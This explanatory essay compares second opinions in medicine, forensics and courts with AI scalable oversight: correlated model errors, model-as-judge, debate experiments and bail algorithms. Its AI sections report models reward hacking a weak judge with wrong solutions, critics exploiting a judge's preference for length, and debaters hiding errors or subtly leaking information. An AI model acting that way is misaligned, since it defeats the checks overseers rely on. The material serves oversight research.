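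The simulation also suggests that many laboratories ask for second opinions on the wrong cases. Most American laboratories with a second-opinion policy require one when a pathologist diagnoses a new invasive cancer. Pathologists rarely misread invasive cancer, so that rule reduced the overall error rate only to 23.9 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. But they misread 52 per cent of biopsies with atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer, and none of the 12 strategies brought that figure below 34 per cent.

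Second opinions helped less with skin biopsies. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* reports a similar simulation, in which a second opinion on every case reduced the error rate only from 47.9 to 44.8 per cent. Diagnoses that were too serious became half as common, but diagnoses that were not serious enough stayed at about 42 per cent. Many pathologists evidently underrated the same lesions, so asking two or three of them repeated the mistake.

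Screening programmes have tried second readings on a much larger scale. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England, where two people read each mammogram (breast X-ray) and further readers settle disagreements. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9 per cent). The first readers would have recalled 4.76 per cent of the women for more tests. Recalling every woman whom either reader was worried about would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but settling the disagreements brought it down to 4.08 per cent. The programme therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than it would have with the first readers alone.

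A Dutch cancer screening programme recalled a woman if either of two readers was worried about her. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), the second reader found 82 additional cancers in 99,013 screenings but also added 530 false positives. An overseer who asks for a second opinion should therefore decide in advance what to do if the two opinions differ.

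In both countries the additional cancers tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have harmed the women who had them. First readers may also take less care when they know that someone else will check, which would make the second reader look more useful than she is. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that in a Spanish programme with 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading would have found 137, a difference that could be due to chance.

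### A trial of compulsory second opinions

The best evidence on whether second opinions change what happens to patients comes from a randomised trial in five Latin American countries, *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004). In half the hospitals, a doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult a colleague of equal or higher rank. The colleague applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first doctor, who made the final decision.

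Across 34 hospitals and 149,276 deliveries, the policy cut the caesarean rate by 7.3 per cent relative to the other hospitals, or about two fewer caesareans per 100 births. The researchers had hoped for a 25 per cent cut, and the result is uncertain because the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 14.5 per cent. Mothers and babies did no worse on any measured outcome, which suggests that the hospitals had avoided unnecessary operations.

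London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that the second doctor agreed with the first 96 per cent of the time, and that only 2 per cent of decisions changed. That is too few to explain the 7 per cent fall in caesareans. Unless the rest of the fall was chance, doctors probably proposed fewer doubtful caesareans once they knew they would have to justify them to a colleague. If so, a second opinion can improve an advisor's behaviour even when the second advisor nearly always agrees.

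### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisors answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means that one advisor's error says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The second term is the extra overlap that correlation produces. On a yes-or-no question, two advisors who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the overseer sees them agree. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

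P(wrong | they agree) = [p² + ρp(1 − p)] / [1 − 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)],

where the bottom line is the probability that they agree at all. For advisors who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are wrong | First advisor's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 45% |
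| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If the two advisors' errors are independent, their agreement cuts the overseer's risk of error from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, agreement cuts the risk only to 6 per cent, and the second advisor misses more than half of the first one's mistakes. The overseer can't tell from a single case whether the errors are correlated, because two advisors who agree look the same either way.

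Fingerprint examiners make some errors that are close to independent and others that are not. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, whose second large study put the rate of wrong identifications at 0.2 per cent, found that no examiner repeated another's wrong identification. To and Cuellar's figures imply that about 75 examiners judged each pair of prints from different people, so each error had dozens of chances to recur. One participant made most of these errors, and a second examiner working alone would very probably have caught them.

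Wrong exclusions were different, since other examiners repeated 15 per cent of them. Only about 4 per cent of answers on true pairs were wrong exclusions, so if errors were independent, other examiners would have repeated about 4 per cent of them. The gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1. A second examiner would still catch most wrong exclusions, but fewer than if errors were independent.

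The way examiners reach each decision may explain the difference. An examiner can exclude a finger because of one apparent discrepancy, and a smear that distorts the print may mislead several examiners in the same way. An identification requires many matching features, and an examiner who sees matches that are not there is probably making a mistake that others would not share. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners unknowingly judged some of the same pairs again after seven months. They repeated only 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions, so even asking the same person twice would expose many errors.

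The examiners in these studies worked alone, so the reassuring result may not hold when colleagues know what the first examiner decided. In the Madrid bombing case, for example, FBI examiners agreed on a wrong match to Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

Seeing the first opinion can affect the second, as breast cancer screening shows. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English centres that hid the first mammogram reader's decision from the second with centres that did not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6 per cent of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0 per cent if it was visible. When the first reader saw no problem, visibility made almost no difference. Readers were apparently reluctant to dismiss a colleague's concern, perhaps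 because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

This matters because the English centres review a case further only when the two readers disagree, so if the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, usually nobody else examines it. About 22.1 per cent of recalled women had cancer when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second, against 20.6 per cent when it was visible. But the centres were not randomly assigned to a method, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions. Hiding a decision cannot affect the person who made it, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

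Courtesy can have a similar effect. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who said they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. In the caesarean trial, the second doctor worked in the same hospital and discussed the case with the first, which may help explain why they agreed so often.

Two advisors who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. A tumour hidden by dense breast tissue is hard for both readers of a mammogram to see, and a second pathologist cannot find cancer in a biopsy that missed it. Shared training may also lead to shared mistakes. Two doctors who learned the same rule for recognising dangerous moles will both overlook the ones that don't fit it.

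Hiding the first opinion from the second advisor is easy and protects against deference. If both advisors rely on the same evidence, the overseer also needs new tests, and if they share the same training, an advisor from another background. But complete separation can lose information, because the first doctor may know something important that is not in the file. A sensible compromise is for the second advisor to write down an opinion before seeing the first one, and then for the two to discuss their differences. The overseer then has a record of two separate judgements and still benefits from the discussion.

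### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another because human experts are slow and expensive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models fail in different ways. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

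Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are tempting, so even people answering independently would tend to choose the same ones. But tempting options alone do not explain why models from the same company matched more often than others. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. More accurate models may match more often because the questions they still get wrong are the most misleading ones, or have errors in the answer key.

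Later studies found that models' errors overlapped strongly on specialised tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. This was partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. Correlated errors also contributed, since a majority of 15 fairly accurate models with independent errors would almost never have been wrong.

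*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other research on different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and GPT-4o is an old model. But when errors are correlated this strongly, a user who consults all three models learns little more than from consulting one.

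### One model checking another

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge scored less accurate models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and scored more accurate models too low, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken. The low scores for more accurate models are a direct problem for weak-to-strong oversight, although a judge that also reads a model's argument might sometimes detect its own mistakes.

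A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company or model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this by having 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. The judgements came partly from the models' written answers and partly from probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

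The formula for two advisors shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that share from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent. A developer choosing a checker should therefore not accept a much less accurate model just because it comes from another company.

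Measuring the errors two models share normally requires knowing the correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without those answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and an overseer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Developers want models that do not contradict themselves, so the method may find fewer errors in better models even if they still share many.

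The researchers also trained a program to pick out the false statements among those that two models had accepted. Its AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing, reached 0.82 on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds. That is a serious weakness for overseeing advanced AI, because the most worrying errors are likely to be on questions for which nobody has collected answers.

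If models become more accurate and their errors become more alike, an overseer who checks one model against another can receive fewer wrong answers, but with a larger share of them approved by the second model. In an invented example, two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8 per cent of questions, and the second exposes 56 per cent of the first one's errors. In a later pair, each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the correlation is 0.6. Both are wrong on 3.1 per cent of questions, and the second exposes only 38 per cent of the first one's errors.

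## Hearing advisors who disagree

When two advisors disagree, an overseer who cannot check either of them still has to choose. Courts let each side attack the other's reasoning before the judge decides. The hope is that she will recognise a mistake when an opponent points it out, even if she could never have found it herself.

An example adapted from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows why this could work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements about rooms and speakers, and breaks one of them. An organiser checking for conflicts at random must check 190 requirements to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the broken one. If an opponent tells her where to look, she needs to check only one. She doesn't have to trust the opponent, because she can see for herself that a speaker is due in two rooms at ten o'clock.

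In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems on the same principle, by having them debate in front of a human judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proposal works as long as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater would then do best by telling the truth, since its opponent could expose anything false. But opponents attack correct answers too, so the judge has to be able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

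### Doubting bad evidence or doubting everything

An opposing expert can affect jurors in two ways. They may become more sensitive to quality, so that they believe flawed studies less and sound ones as much as before. Or they may become more sceptical and believe both less. To tell these apart, researchers have to test both sound and flawed studies, with and without an opposing expert. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of jurors who believe the study:

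| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60 | 60 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors more sensitive | 60 | 30 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors more sceptical | 40 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only the flawed study would see belief fall in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that the sceptical jurors had learned something.

In a 2008 study by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some read no opposing testimony, while others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either did or did not address the defence expert's methods. The opposing testimony made jurors doubt all the expert testimony, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound, and convict more often. Whether the prosecution expert discussed the methods made no difference.

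The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, in which Kovera looks back on 30 years of such research, reports that jurors doubted both experts because they took the disagreement as a sign that scientists did not generally accept the research. That inference is weak in a trial, because a lawyer can often hire an opposing expert whatever the quality of the study. If lawyers find an opposing expert for nine in ten sound studies and nine in ten flawed ones, the presence of an opposing expert is no evidence about the study's quality. The inference would be sensible if the two experts had met by chance.

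Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had already found the same general scepticism in a dissertation of three studies, which used a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility, and a murder trial. The last study also tried improvements to the opposing testimony, which Levett thought might help but needed more testing.

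### When jurors did learn something

A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) had 155 mock jurors consider a sexual assault case in which a forensic expert overstated what a hair comparison could show. Jurors then received a correction, either from a defence expert or in the judge's instructions. Jurors who heard the defence expert learned the limits of the evidence, and more of them voted to acquit. The judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts.

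The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Every juror in the hair experiment heard invalid testimony, so nobody knows whether the defence expert would have undermined a careful and accurate hair examiner just as much. In both experiments, verdicts moved towards the side that called the opposing expert.

The jurors also had to learn different things. A defence expert can explain in one sentence that hairs from different people may look alike, and a juror can apply that immediately. A flaw in a study's design is harder to use, because the juror has to work out how it could have produced the result. This second explanation fits another experiment that Kovera describes, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain how a study's flaws undermined its conclusions. That demonstration did make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research.

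Jurors can also learn what to look for before any expert testifies. FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* describes a short video about how examiners compare fingerprints and which conclusions US Justice Department guidelines allow them to state. Researchers tested the video using a 45-minute mock trial with either high- or low-quality fingerprint testimony. People who had not seen the video rated the two kinds about equally. Those who had seen it rated the low-quality testimony and the expert who gave it lower, typically by about half a standard deviation.

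The video did not make people distrust good testimony, a result the hair experiment could not have shown. But it did not change their verdicts, and special jury instructions again had no effect. A court could show every jury the same video at little cost, but the video could only cover types of evidence for which someone has already settled what an expert may claim.

### Cross-examination and joint questioning

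In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination, opposing experts and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from any bad science that judges let through. Kovera reports that scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice when a study lacked a control group, but not when a psychological test gave unreliable results or a study failed to measure what it was supposed to. A missing control group may be the easiest of these flaws to expose, because a lawyer can ask what the expert compared the results with, and the jury will hear that there was no comparison.

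Lawyers may attack sound research as readily as flawed research. Kovera and two colleagues gave attorneys descriptions of an expert's research, some sound and some flawed, and asked what they would do. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, regardless of the study's quality. In their plans for cross-examination, they rarely mentioned the flaws in the study's design, and they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. If lawyers attack good and bad research in the same way, jurors cannot judge its quality from the attack, and general scepticism seems more reasonable.

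Australian courts, and later English ones, have tried letting the experts testify together, which lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet before the trial and list the points on which they agree and disagree. At the trial, the judge leads a discussion in which the experts can question each other. An expert can then correct a misleading answer immediately, instead of relying on a lawyer who may not have understood it. The list also leaves the judge with fewer questions to decide, although these are likely to be the hardest, and the more confident speaker may still persuade the judge. None of the juror experiments above tested this arrangement.

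### AI debates about a hidden text

In the first successful experiments with debate as a way to supervise AI, judges could be sure that a debater's quotations were genuine, which jurors rarely can. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about a story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In debate, one debater argued for each answer, while in consultancy a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. They could still leave out an inconvenient sentence, but in a debate the opponent could quote it.

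Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended up 80 per cent sure of the correct answer scored −0.42. If she was 80 per cent sure of the wrong one, she scored −2.42. The logarithm makes it best for judges to report their real confidence, and the penalty for extra rounds stops them from continuing until they have seen the whole story.

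Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, but with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. Both people and language models acted as judges. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies:

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
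| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Scepticism alone cannot explain the higher accuracy in debate. The judges had to pick one of two answers, and a judge who distrusts both debaters equally can only guess. Debate therefore helped the judges tell a true answer from a false one, something opposing experts mostly failed to help jurors do.

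Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant. In debate, nearly half of the mistakes involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence, which better debaters should do less often. GPT-4, now an old model, made a poor debater. It often repeated quotations, and it defended wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better against it than against human consultants.

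Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The debate result is encouraging for supervising stronger models, which will presumably be more persuasive, but it depended on the quotations. When debaters could argue but not quote, model judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story to support it. When debaters could quote but not argue, model judges did better than when debaters could do both, so the arguments, on balance, helped the side that was wrong.

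### When the judge can see everything

When an AI system is better than its overseer at mathematics, there may be no text hidden from the overseer for the system to quote. Both can read the problem, but the overseer cannot solve it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions. Three had a text hidden from the judge, and the others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models acted as judges, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

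When judges could not see the text, debate helped all but the weakest, though every judge would have done better by reading the text. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Of the two judges whose ability made them the most realistic test, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not clearly improve. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it.

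Beating consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. A real AI advisor would normally give the answer it thinks is correct. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, the consultant was right on 84 per cent of the text questions with nothing hidden, and a judge who always agreed would have been too. For similar reasons, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges, lets the consultant choose its answer.

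In this fairer version of consultancy, judges were just as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where the advisor faced an opponent, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. Whether this reduces errors overall depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose an opponent leads a judge to reject an additional 30 per cent of the wrong answers and an additional 5 per cent of the right ones. If the advisor is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, the judge avoids six errors and makes four new ones. If it is wrong on only five, the judge avoids one or two errors and makes about five new ones.

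Later experiments with human judges also had modest results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and consultancy on scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the study collected 507 human judgements. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference. When several people combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per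 cent.

These judges were much less accurate than the people in Khan's experiment, who reached 88 per cent. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differed, but the lack of quotations probably explains part of the gap. Without quotations, a person who has never heard of mirror life cannot confirm what either debater claims about it.

Carro's model judges started out much more accurate, and debate had mixed effects on them. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance.

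### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why debate helps some model judges and not others. They had a stronger model write a computer program or solve a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model say whether the solution was right and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. They tested five such pairs of models.

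In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and made no difference to the results. The judges in those pairs also did less checking of their own. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

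Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions failed together, we cannot tell from the experiment which matters more. But the second condition fits the research on jurors. When a critic says that a program fails if the input is zero, the judge can try that input, but a judge who only notes that the critic disagrees is in the same position as a juror who concludes that scientists are divided.

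Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. A developer who wants a verdict on a single answer could therefore save money by asking for only one critique.

Very weak judges may do better when advisors cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method similar to the joint questioning of experts, in which two AI consultants resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of consultants, the weakest judges scored 6.3 per cent higher on average than with a debate, while two stronger groups of judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 per cent lower. This may be because weak judges find it easier to follow an agreement than to decide between opposing arguments.

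Debate between AI systems can be fairer than a court trial in at least one respect. Michael and colleagues list common criticisms of adversarial trials, including that the side with the more skilful lawyer has an advantage and that prosecutors usually have more money. A developer can remove both advantages by having copies of one model argue both sides, but copies tend to make the same mistakes.

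### Training a model against a critic

Most of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted to use it in training, with the judge as the grader.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In ordinary training, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

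With the critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 per cent in ordinary training. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and training on known answers. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

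In early runs, the critic also wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers solved this by limiting critics to 150 words. They think that critics will usually learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction. They acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error, and a court that limits an expert's time faces the same trade-off.

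### Errors an opponent cannot find

The argument for debate assumes that an opponent can find the mistakes in a dishonest argument, but some may be too well hidden. In experiments around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong without either being able to say where the error was. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and to a judge it looks the same as a long argument that is correct. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem in their debates about stories, where an opponent could usually answer a false claim with a quotation.

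*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical solution. The opponent estimates how likely each step of an argument is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Suppose that an argument has 100 steps and one is false, but nobody can tell which. The opponent can say that each step is 99 per cent likely to be true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The first debater cannot easily gain by disputing the estimates, because it doesn't know which step is false either. The proof concerns idealised debaters and computations, and doesn't establish whether language models can give such careful estimates.

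Even an honest debate that reaches the right verdict can influence a judge in other ways. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is safe. The one that correctly says it is could choose, from many true facts, those that also make a rival construction company look bad. The judge would reach the right verdict on the bridge but also think less of the company, which was not part of the question.

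Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use a mathematical model of a debater who makes a series of estimates. Each estimate has to be accurate only to within some tolerance, so the debater can shift it slightly without losing the debate. These shifts carry information about a second question. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the size of each shift, until the answer to the second question is fully revealed. A debater who halves the shifts to make them harder to notice therefore needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work. They have not shown that any AI system shifts its estimates in this way, though human experts do select points that favour their side.

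### Questioning a single model

Most people who ask an AI system for advice hear from only one model, like the judge in consultancy. Zhang and colleagues examine when such a user can safely accept the model's answer. The user questions the model about details, but only checks that she carries out herself count as evidence. She accepts the answer after a fixed number of successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. If she knows how likely each check is to miss an error, she can limit her risk of accepting a false answer, however persuasive the model is.

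Some problems have good checks. Multiplying two large tables of numbers is slow, but a wrong result passes a quick random test at most half the time. The chance that it passes five independent tests is at most 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent, and the chance that it passes ten is at most about 0.1 per cent.

But people make mistakes when they check. If the user carries out each test correctly 98 per cent of the time, and any slip makes her reject the answer, she will accept a correct answer 90 per cent of the time after five tests and only 82 per cent of the time after ten. Tiredness would lower these rates further. Each additional test makes her less likely to accept a false answer but more likely to reject a correct one, so she has to decide which error is worse.

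The conference organiser from the start of this section is worse off than the user with the tables. If she checks one requirement in 200 at random, she will usually miss a single conflict, so she may need an opponent to tell her where to look. A patient who wants to know whether she needs back surgery may have no suitable check, because none of the questions she can ask has a known chance of revealing a mistaken diagnosis.

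Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult academic questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations cannot show how reliably a human would carry out the checks.

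## Deciding when to override the advisor

An overseer may still disagree with the advice after hearing all the arguments from the advisor and its opponents. Suppose the advisor answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the overseer 75 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 300 times. The advisor will be right in 225 of those cases (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25) and the overseer in 75 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.75). Although she answers most questions correctly, she will be wrong in three-quarters of the cases where she disagrees with the advisor.

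If she overrides the advisor at every disagreement, she will be right 75 per cent of the time, as if she had no advisor. If she never does, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. To do better than that, she needs private information, meaning something relevant that the advisor did not take into account. If the advisor is right with probability a and the overseer with probability h, an override makes an error less likely only when

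P(information | advisor wrong) / P(information | advisor right) > a(1 − h) / [(1 − a)h],

where the probabilities on the left refer to cases in which the two disagree. In the example, the right-hand side is 3. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient moved during a scan, and that this happens in 40 per cent of the disagreements in which a scan-reading program is wrong but only 10 per cent of those in which it is right. The ratio is 4, so she should override the program. In 1,000 scans, she would correct 30 of its errors and introduce about 22 new ones, which raises accuracy from 90 to about 90.8 per cent. Even a good clue may bring only a small gain.

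The odds depend heavily on how good the advisor is:

| Advisor right | Overseer right | Odds that the advisor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 1 to 2 |
| 80% | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 99% | 75% | 33 to 1 |

Correlated errors make overrides riskier. With a correlation of 0.3, the odds in the 90 per cent row rise to about 5 to 1, because the overseer shares more of the advisor's mistakes and catches fewer of them. But an advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right only 60 per cent of the time on some kinds of case, such as children's X-rays. In those cases the overseer should usually trust her own judgment.

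An overseer may also have good reason to override an advisor that is probably right. Suppose a program finds no cancer, but the doctor still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of it after allowing for the program's accuracy. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, she should order a biopsy whenever the chance is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. An override can therefore mean that the overseer estimates the risk differently, or that she agrees about the risk but weighs the two kinds of error differently, and studies of judges have had to separate these explanations.

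### Judges and algorithms apart

Bail judges decide which defendants can go home before trial, which mainly requires predicting who will miss court or commit a crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to make that prediction from recorded facts. They simulated what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to release, using differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the program could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did. It could instead have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

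The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and jailing low-risk defendants whose current charge was serious. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk, not just the next most dangerous. A second program, trained to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, did better than the judges did. It presumably learned their usual habits without the variation from case to case. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal.

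Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results, at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions in which such mistakes occurred was a clear improvement. Whether it would be better to let the algorithm make all the decisions depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with crime.

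These simulations model a program working alone. They suggest that its advice is worth hearing, but they cannot show what happens when a judge hears it and then decides for herself.

### What happens when judges overrule the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who made the final decision themselves. For each defendant, the judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

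The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because lenient judges release riskier people on purpose and would look worse in a simple count of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how many people she releases will get the same results at that rate. Fewer of her released defendants will miss court or be arrested if she notices real dangers that the algorithm does not detect, and more will if she sees dangers that are not there.

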